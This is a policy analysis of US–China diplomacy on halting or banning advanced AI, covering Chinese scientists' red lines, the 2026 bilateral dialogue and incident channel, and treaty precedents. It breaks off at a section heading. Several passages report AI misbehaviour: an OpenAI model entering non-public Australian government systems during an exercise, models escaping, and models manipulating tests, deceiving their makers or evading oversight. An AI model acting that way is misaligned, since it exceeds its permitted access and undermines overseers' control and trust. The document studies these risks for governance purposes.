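Much of the Chinese support for stopping AI comes from a small group of scientists who meet foreign colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, started the meetings in October 2023 with Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, and the Western researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

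In Beijing in March 2024, 24 experts agreed on five red lines for AI: copying or improving itself autonomously, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving its makers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* compares the task to the cooperation that helped prevent nuclear war. Under the first red line, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. American companies' thresholds for AI research address a similar danger, but the red line's exception for human approval is broad. A company whose models do nearly all of its research could say that its staff had approved the work.

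At the Venice meeting that September, the scientists proposed in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that frontier developers "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that their systems will not cross the red lines. Models would need only limited testing until they reached early-warning thresholds, and much stronger evidence after that. Countries could enforce the standards by denying market access to those who ignored them. Each government would inspect its own companies at first, which would probably suit Beijing and Washington better than the draft treaty's foreign inspectors.

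The group called for red lines again in Shanghai in July 2025, and for research on AI that is safe by design. In London in April 2026, it proposed that governments and developers set thresholds for cyberattack capability that would trigger testing and "delayed release", and put them in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026) published the statement in Chinese and English. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, and the scientists wrote that delays are especially important for such models because a developer cannot recall them after release. They added that the delays need not be permanent.

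Yao and Zhang have supported both a ban and conditional rules. They signed the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence call for a prohibition, and they wrote conditional rules when they had to agree on details with other experts. These positions are compatible, since someone can want thresholds for today's models and a ban on superintelligence. But as their proposals became more specific, they became more conditional.

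Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. In April 2026, on a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders, he said that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Tsinghua scholar Dong Ting wants scientists from several countries to work out how outsiders could test a system without seeing its weights or trade secrets. Dong concedes that politics would still affect where the scientists drew the red lines.

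### How close are they to power?

Some of these people can reach China's leaders. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed the Beijing red lines, according to AI Safety in China. Yao, Zeng and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who also signed them, help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Zheng Nanning, another computer scientist, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later, he warned publicly that recursive self-improvement could cause people to lose control of AI.

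The scientists' access does not give them authority. CnAISDA's Chinese name describes it as a research network, and it appears to have no power to regulate companies. A scientist's signature does not commit the Chinese government, just as Geoffrey Hinton's does not commit the US government. But Chinese academics are less free than Western ones to contradict their government, so their repeated signatures suggest that it at least tolerates these views. It may also find this arrangement useful, because the scientists can explore an agreement with foreigners while officials remain free to disown it.

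Chinese scholars can support cooperation with the United States without welcoming American proposals. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua argued in 2025 that the two countries should rebuild trust to deal with the existential risks of AI. In an essay for *AI Development, Applications and Governance in China and the United States* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), she presented AI safety as a subject that relations between the countries should not ignore. But when the *Global Times* asked her about Amodei's essay, she pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

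### What companies and institutes have promised

The main safety pledge by Chinese companies has no halt clause. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed it in December 2024 in an effort organised by a national industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about risks. Seven months earlier, in Seoul, Zhipu had promised to stop at a threshold.

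A government research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, led work on a longer version in July 2025. ITHome's *China AI Safety Commitments Framework Released* (2025) reports that this version added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks, and that the institute planned to work with signatories on disclosure and testing. Progress seems to have been slow. In its *Research Report on AI Safety Governance* (2026), the institute wrote that the industry still urgently needed a comprehensive and systematic framework for action.

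The clearest Chinese text on halting is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing. It sets "yellow lines", which give early warning, and "red lines", which mark intolerable risk. Under the framework, a model below the yellow line can go into ordinary use with monitoring, while one between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

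The laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models from mid-2025 against these lines. It found that none had crossed a red line, or even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Those models are now far out of date. The framework is only a recommendation, but it shows that Chinese researchers can write a conditional halt that an American safety team would recognise.

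The leading Chinese developers do not appear to have adopted it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models with long technical reports, and in that respect they are more open than OpenAI or Anthropic. Some of the reports include tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. But none of the three was on METR's December 2025 list of safety frameworks, so outsiders had no published threshold to hold them to. A promise to halt would also be harder to reconcile with their business, because they can't recall weights once they have released them.

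### Concern, advantage or resistance?

Analysts disagree about why Beijing has begun to talk more about loss of control, but real concern is part of the reason. Sheehan and Singer conclude that Framework 2.0 was written mainly for a domestic audience, since the Cyberspace Administration released it during a Chinese cybersecurity week, not at the United Nations a week later. A government interested only in its image abroad would have chosen the United Nations. The Communist Party, which tries to control what citizens read, also has its own reasons to fear a machine it cannot control. Even so, Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives development more weight than risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric.

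In DigiChina's forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, suggests another motive. In her view, Chinese officials treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while China's models lagged. Now that those models are near the frontier, she says, China has to address other countries' fears if it wants to lead on AI governance. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and whether action will follow.

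A more suspicious explanation is that China talks about safety to slow down the American companies leading in AI. The September episode is some evidence against this. If that were Beijing's main aim, it could have praised Amodei's request that those companies slow down and ignored the rest of his essay, but officials attacked him. This is only a rough test, because he also proposed chip controls that would have hurt China directly, and Chinese ministries were unlikely to overlook them.

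Resistance to rules written in Washington best explains the Chinese government's official record. Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", and Chinese leaders keep referring the subject to the United Nations or to China's own organisation. The White House rejects global control of AI, and this disagreement is another obstacle to a ban that needs a global institution. The two governments have nevertheless begun to discuss AI directly.

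These motives can coexist. Concern about losing control could lead Beijing to accept either a ban or a conditional halt, but its distrust of American rules makes it likely to reject any halt that lets Washington choose the thresholds, judge the tests or keep the chips. Chinese scientists have drafted conditional rules that avoid some of these problems by having each country test its own systems. The best-known detailed plan for a ban, by contrast, comes from an American institute. Beijing would probably find a conditional halt easier to discuss than a ban, but it has not yet said what it would stop.

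## What have the United States and China agreed on so far?

The United States and China have agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. They agreed in 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2026 the US treasury secretary said their leaders had applied a similar principle to major military operations. Neither government has promised the other that it will ban, halt or slow development of any AI system.

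### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

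Biden and Xi got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments reported the understanding. It resembles a very small ban, since it rules out one use of AI immediately, without any test or threshold. But the two countries gave up almost nothing, because the United States had adopted the same policy for itself in 2022 and China had no evident wish to let a machine launch its missiles. The understanding also gave neither country a way to check the other's nuclear command systems.

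### Trade negotiators take over

The talks resumed under President Trump. During his visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI, according to People's Daily Online's *AI for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility* (2026). The same article, published in June, accused American politicians and companies of smearing China's AI industry and putting up barriers to cooperation. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

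By July, officials were planning to meet in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. These would be the first US–China talks on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The talks took place within a round of trade negotiations, and on 24 September China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)).

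Diplomats and science officials had handled the 2024 talks. Fudan University saw a practical reason for moving them to trade teams, which already met often and had a fairly stable relationship. It expected the move to shift the talks towards trade questions such as export controls. Trade negotiators also have better access to their leaders than most AI specialists do. But they are used to exchanging concessions, so a government could end up withholding a safety measure until it gets a better deal on tariffs or chips.

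### What the leaders announced in Washington

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments then published separate lists of results, which described nearly the same arrangement under different names:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
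| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Change of terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, so the Dialogue's American name doesn't mean that the two countries are discussing the systems a ban would forbid.

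The difference in names is harmless in itself, but it shows that an American account of what "both leaders" agreed may include points that Beijing has not confirmed in its own words.

Xinhua reported that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups because they could help keep disputes from escalating.

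### An alarm without instructions

The leaders left most of the incident channel undefined. Axios noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, neither government had publicly said who would staff it, what counted as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

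The definition could determine, for example, whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about an incident in June 2026. An OpenAI model in an internal training and evaluation exercise entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, though OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations for the channel, has described it as a way for either government to report a serious incident involving its own models, which might cover the Australian case. But before the summit, Stan reports, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats, a standard the Australian case probably would not meet.

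The decision whether to report would be harder if a model had entered a Chinese government system. An American official who reported it would be admitting to an intrusion, but staying silent would risk China discovering it and assuming that the United States had attacked. In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

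A government also can't pass on a warning it hasn't received, and in the cases known so far, the developer's staff were usually the first to learn that a model had escaped. In October the White House instructed companies to report rogue behaviour, which helps on the American side.

Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", a useful comparison because the United States and the Soviet Union also started with very little. The direct link they set up in 1963 was mainly equipment for sending messages. They did not agree until 1971 on a list of events that required immediate notice, including any unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The side whose weapon was involved also had to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. An AI version of that duty would come close to a conditional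 halt, because a government that reported an escaped model would have to shut it down.

A communication channel also works only if the other side is willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined.

### What happened in Shenzhen?

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" in the next stage. These would cover testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had not mentioned either subject.

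Exchanging testing practices would be easier than exchanging results, because a laboratory can explain how it checks whether a model will help make a weapon without revealing what any particular model did. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even this. The American government has made the exchange harder by classifying the cyber tests used to determine which models its June order covers, since China would presumably want to know about those tests in particular.

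Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for human control. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi asked for more "communication and coordination" on the safety risks of AI. It mentions neither the Dialogue nor the exchange of testing practices.

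Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control and suppress AI, which is compatible with supporting guardrails if they are very weak.

Bessent gave the most specific account the next day. He told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

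Those are two different rules. A general who approved an operation and then left drones to pick their own targets would satisfy the second but break the first. The first would go beyond existing American policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and allows some weapons to select and attack targets on their own. Later in the interview, Bessent spoke only of major operations, so the second, narrower rule is probably closer to what he meant.

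Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention a military understanding. Beijing may have left it out of a short summary, and the idea fits what Xi says about human control. But both governments had reported the nuclear understanding in 2024, so the omission is a reason for caution. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

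### Has the Dialogue met?

American and Chinese officials discussed AI at the September trade talks, though whether that counts as a meeting depends on the definition. Both governments implied that it was the first exchange when they called the November session the "next exchange". The September discussion appears to have produced the Dialogue and the incident channel.

It is less clear whether the November exchange took place. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting would advance the Dialogue, so officials may have held the exchange in Shenzhen or counted the leaders' own conversation as the exchange. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session, published an agenda or released any shared testing practices.

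### Where each side says cooperation ends

When Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel in September, Trump said he did not want new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reports. A week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down proposals for closer cooperation while announcing the White House Accord with American companies. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, welcomed dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

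Bessent describes wider cooperation, but it still excludes anything that would make the United States lose its lead. He told his New York audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. After Shenzhen, he argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

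This remark helps explain why the two governments could accept a rule about who approves a military operation. Unlike a halt, such a rule leaves both countries free to build better models.

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The talks went ahead anyway, which is mildly encouraging for diplomacy on AI.

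Xi has sounded more interested in cooperation. In Washington he said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). He has not publicly proposed a limit that would bind Chinese and American developers equally, so it is unclear whether he would accept one.

### Parts of a conditional agreement

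A conditional halt agreement between the two countries would need at least a common way to test models, a duty to report dangerous results to the other side, a required response to those results, and a way to check compliance. The governments have started work on the first two.

| What they discussed or agreed | Who has reported it | Relation to the two structures | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
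| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Both | A ban on one use of AI, not on development | Verification |
| Regular dialogue, May and September 2026 | Both | Could serve either structure | A mandate to negotiate limits |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both | Could report that a condition for halting had been met | A definition, staff and a required response |
| Exchange of testing practices, planned for November 2026 | United States | Could lead to common tests and thresholds | Agreed tests, and access to results |
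| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | United States | A ban on one use of AI, not on development | A published text and a settled scope |

The incident channel is the most promising of these because two governments could probably agree to halt after certain incidents sooner than they could agree on what a capability test showed. But a model might automate AI research without causing any incident.

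To ban superintelligence, governments would first need an agreement that it should not exist yet and a way to find secret training runs. Nothing in the official accounts suggests that the United States and China have discussed either. They have accepted outright prohibitions only on uses of AI that neither appeared to want.

### Could talking replace stopping?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think the talks make a halt less likely. A US president facing public alarm about AI can point to a dialogue with China without doing anything to slow American companies. Xi can present himself as a responsible partner while doing just as little. Developers continue to train more capable models while officials spend months deciding what counts as an incident.

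The record since 2024 gives this view some support. The Geneva talks had no second round, and the new Dialogue has produced no published result since it was created in September. The men who created it have also set limits on what it can become. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

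There is little sign that the talks displaced a stronger agreement, since Trump had opposed binding limits long before the Dialogue existed and Beijing had not offered any. A more likely drawback is that the talks relieve some of the public pressure for such an agreement. But officials who already know each other and share some technical vocabulary could negotiate much faster after a serious accident.

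Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne suggests that tariffs are likely to take up much of the meeting. Even a short agreed list of incidents that each country must report would be better evidence of progress than another general statement about human control.

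## Do leading and trailing powers prefer different structures?

A leading country will usually want a halt that keeps its rival behind, and a trailing country will want one that lets it catch up. An immediate ban preserves the gap between them by stopping both today. A conditional halt can either preserve the gap or close it, depending on whether the halt applies to everyone once the first model crosses the threshold or only to that model's developer.

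### How large is the American lead?

Published estimates mostly put China three to eight months behind the United States. In the newest, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a public American model first reached the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The gap had grown from 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights a month earlier, because this measure increases by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out.

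Other measures show a larger gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model on tests of cyber ability, from China's Z.ai, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The research group Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a performance gap of only about 3%, the lowest on record, but this doesn't readily convert into months.

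These estimates compare released models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The countries differ much more in computing power. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China could therefore match the United States in model quality and still be unable to run nearly as many models.

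### Three rules for a six-month gap

Suppose that the leader is six months ahead and that both countries gain one level of capability a month. The leader starts at level 6, the follower at level 0, and the dangerous threshold is level 18. The leader reaches the threshold in month 12. If any halt is still in force in month 18, the countries' positions are:

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
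| No rule | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Immediate ban | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Threshold that stops only the country that crosses it | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Threshold that stops both when either crosses it | 18 | 12 | 6 |

Of the three halts, the leader should prefer the shared threshold, which preserves its lead, as a ban would, and allows 12 more levels of useful AI. The individual threshold is its worst option because each month of halting shortens its lead by a month until the follower reaches the threshold. Even a four-month halt would leave the leader only two months ahead.

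The follower should prefer the individual threshold, the only structure that lets it catch up. Its second choice is harder to predict. The ban and the shared threshold both leave it six levels behind. The shared threshold gives it better AI for its own economy, but the same six-month gap may matter far more at a higher level of capability.

*Agreements Have a Clock* gives an idea of how much more. In its model, AI speeds up AI research, and capability ranges from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, crossing this range takes 18 months, with the second half taking only about three months. When the leader is at the bottom of the range, a follower six months behind trails by about 6% of the range. By the model's equations, a follower still six months behind when the leader reached the top would trail by about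 70%.

A shared threshold set late could therefore freeze a huge difference in power. A trailing country that expects progress to accelerate might prefer an immediate ban, or insist on a threshold that takes effect before the acceleration. The leader would gain from a later threshold. They can at least bargain over the threshold, since moving it doesn't require changing the rest of the agreement.

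The individual threshold may hurt the leader less than the table suggests, because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer. In the same model, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's advances and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. But the 12 months is an assumption borrowed from the AI Futures Project, and the 81% was chosen to match it. Scher and colleagues expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up after only about six months of an American pause.

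### What if the lead is larger, or the prize is?

A country with a two-year lead could halt for a year, finish its safeguards and still be a year ahead. It might accept an individual threshold, or even stop without an agreement. Its rival would find a ban much harder to accept, because it would be agreeing to stay two years behind. If the gap is only three months, as Raschka's figures suggest, a freeze would leave the follower only slightly behind, but an ordinary pause under an individual threshold could use up the leader's whole advantage.

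A small gap can also make both countries race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to pause or race towards superintelligence. When the states are nearly level and care more about losing than about catastrophe, racing is the only stable outcome, since skipping a few safety precautions could decide who wins. With a wider gap, in some cases the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. A leader fears the same outcome from an individual threshold, although under a working agreement the follower would also have to stop when it reached the threshold.

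Each power's preference depends heavily on what it thinks the winner would get. If both believe superintelligence would safely give its owner control over the other country, the leader has little reason to accept any of the three rules. The follower, which would otherwise expect to lose, might welcome a ban it would normally resent, because staying six months behind forever is better than being subject to a rival. It may also consider sabotage or war if the leader refuses. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence would lead to great-power conflict and that even the winner would have put its own survival at risk.

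If both governments believe that superintelligence would destroy everyone, the gap between them hardly matters. Neither can win by building it, so both should accept a ban, or any shared threshold that stops development in time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence. This common interest is the best argument that two hostile countries could agree on either structure.

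Most leaders probably believe something in between. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the other numbers here are illustrative. Count a safe victory as 1, a safe defeat as 0 and a catastrophe as a loss of *C*. Suppose that a country that keeps to a mutual pause has a 20% chance of eventually winning, and that breaking the pause would raise this to 80%. Keeping the agreement is then worth 0.2, while breaking it is worth:

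0.85 × 0.8 − 0.15 × *C*

The two are equal when *C* is 3.2, so the country should keep its word if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about three times as bad as victory would be good. If the loser shared enough of the benefits to make a safe defeat worth 0.3, this threshold would fall to about 1.9. Promises to share the gains from AI could therefore make a halt more stable, which agrees with the direction of Roussel and colleagues' results.

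Human extinction would surely pass either test, but only if the decision-maker accepts the 15% estimate, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. For a president who puts the risk at 2%, a catastrophe would have to be about 29 times as bad as victory is good. The paper argues that a pause is becoming more plausible because more people see uncontrolled AI as very harmful. Much of its evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, which tell us less about the two governments. Two of its authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence.

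### How suspicion changes the choice

The calculation above assumes that a country can break the agreement without the other noticing. Fear of such cheating makes an early halt more attractive, because a country that breaks an immediate ban starts far below the dangerous level and needs a long programme to reach it, which gives the other side time to find out. If both countries instead stop at a shared threshold close to that level, a short secret training run might be enough to reach it.

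The individual threshold is especially hard to police. While the leader waits, the follower may legally continue large training runs, which could hide a forbidden one. In a freeze, though, the follower has more reason to be suspicious than the leader does, because a leader that cheats immediately gains capabilities nobody else can match, while a follower that cheats must first close a six-month gap.

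*Agreements Have a Clock* models how this suspicion limits a mutual pause. In its main example, the pause can last 18.9 months before deterring a secret advance costs more than the countries gain by cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out a pause from the start. If both countries also commit to verified safety research, the limit is 25.5 months. These durations depend on assumed payoffs for each country and are not forecasts.

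In the same model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. America's large advantage in chips should therefore make a pause less risky for Washington, but it also gives Beijing more to fear from a secret American project.

Closer inspection can expose the secrets that give a country its advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that a state might prefer an arms race to verification that revealed too much. The leader has more to lose, since an inspector who sees how it trains its models might help its rival copy them. A column in Jewish World Review argues that trust between the two countries is unrealistic but that "mutual visibility can be achieved". They would still have to decide what to make visible. Confirming that a data centre is idle is enough to check a halt, but judging whether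 a model has crossed a capability threshold may require access to the model itself.

### Trailing powers that refused a freeze

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic work. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. The plan stalled at the United Nations, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

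The trailing power saw the Baruch Plan as one that would stop it immediately and the leader later. The Chinese complaint about the order of Amodei's steps is similar. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology and usually start with narrow, practical steps. The Baruch Plan's failure also fits that argument.

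The comparison with 1946 makes a superintelligence ban look less feasible than it is, for two reasons. In 1946 the United States had a working atomic bomb and the Soviet Union did not, but nobody has superintelligence yet. A bomb also stays under its owner's control, so the Soviet Union could reasonably expect to be safer once it had one. A country that thinks superintelligence might be uncontrollable has less reason to want its own.

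When the Partial Test Ban Treaty appeared in 1963, China was in a position like the Soviet Union's earlier one. Because the treaty left underground tests legal, the United States and the Soviet Union could use their experience to keep improving their weapons. China, which had not yet tested a bomb, denounced the treaty as a fraud, refused to sign and carried out its first test, above ground, in October 1964. France, which had tested its first bomb in 1960, also refused to sign.

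A trailing country will see little merit in a rule that takes effect just after the leaders have got what they need. But China is much closer to the American frontier in AI today than it was to the superpowers in nuclear weapons in 1963. China would help write the terms of an AI agreement, and the countries complaining of being excluded would be those further behind.

### Trailing powers that accepted one

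Japan formally accepted naval inferiority in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with 1.75 each for France and Italy. Japan had wanted 7 tons to America's 10 and settled for 6. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Japan also knew that American shipyards could easily outbuild its own if the race continued.

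The treaty shows that a trailing power may accept a rule that preserves a gap if it gets something in return and expects to fall further behind otherwise. China has far less computing power than the United States, so Washington might be able to offer a similar bargain, for example by relaxing its chip controls. But the Chinese government would have to believe it was losing the race, and the estimates of a three-month gap give it little reason to.

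Battleships were also much easier to limit than AI. They took years to build, and foreign governments could count them. Even so, the navies moved part of their competition to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty left unlimited. A cap on training computation could similarly push developers towards better algorithms. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which ended two years later.

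The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons froze a much larger gap. It opened for signature in 1968 and recognised only five nuclear powers, the countries that had tested a bomb before 1967. The others got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament. Many also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. Nearly every country joined, but India called the arrangement discriminatory and never did.

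Most of those countries had no serious prospect of building a bomb and were glad to know their neighbours wouldn't build one either. China is not in that position with AI. The treaty is a better guide to how other countries might respond if the United States and China agreed on a halt and then asked everyone else to join.

### What happens when a halt ends suddenly?

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty or inspections. By then the United States had carried out roughly twice as many tests as the Soviet Union. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but it did not do so then. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume, and tested a bomb on 1 September. It carried out dozens more tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion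 ever, so it had clearly prepared during the halt. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the first Soviet test.

An informal freeze between enemies lasted almost three years, longer than any AI company has promised to stop. The side that prepared to restart also benefited. Under an AI halt, a country could obey every limit on training while building data centres, collecting data and designing its next model. It might then gain months on a rival that had let its teams disperse. The leader in the worked case could lose its advantage this way even if nobody cheated. Secret training runs also could not be detected from abroad, as most nuclear tests could be during the freeze.

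The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaties limiting nuclear missiles and missile defences in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the aim of arms control in this period as limiting whatever created instability on both sides. Agreement at near-equality seems to contradict Roussel and colleagues, who find racing most likely when two states are level. The difference is probably that by 1972 each side could destroy the other even if it was slightly behind. A small lead could not bring victory, so neither side gave up much by agreeing to a freeze. If a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, near-equality would not encourage restraint in the same way.

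### Wagman's proposal: agree when to brake

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries negotiate when to brake rather than how fast AI should move. Shlomit Wagman formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering. In her view, the countries can disagree about privacy, censorship and military AI as long as they agree that neither benefits from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, speed up the development of their successors, evade oversight or enable catastrophic biological or cyber harm.

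They would settle on early warning signs in advance. Her examples are:

- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does on its own
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in the use of computing power
- development practices that leave people less able to see what autonomous systems are doing

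If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would slow or pause specified work before any model had that ability. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be likely enough to be detected, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the rational choice.

This is a conditional halt with an early trigger. If AI progress is accelerating, stopping early would lock in a smaller difference in power than stopping at a late capability threshold, which should appeal to China. Unlike under a ban, the United States could keep developing AI until the warning signs appeared. But if only the country that showed the signs had to slow down, the United States would probably have to slow first and would lose part of its lead. Washington would probably accept the agreement only if it required both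 countries to slow down when either showed the signs.

The choice of triggers for a halt could favour one side. A trailing country that is catching up often grows faster because it starts from a smaller base. If China doubled its computing power while the United States increased its own by half, China's growth rate would look more alarming, even though the United States would have added several times as many chips. China would therefore want triggers based on a country's total computing power or capability, while the United States would do better with triggers based on growth. Both could defend their preference on safety grounds.

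### Who can keep a ban in force?

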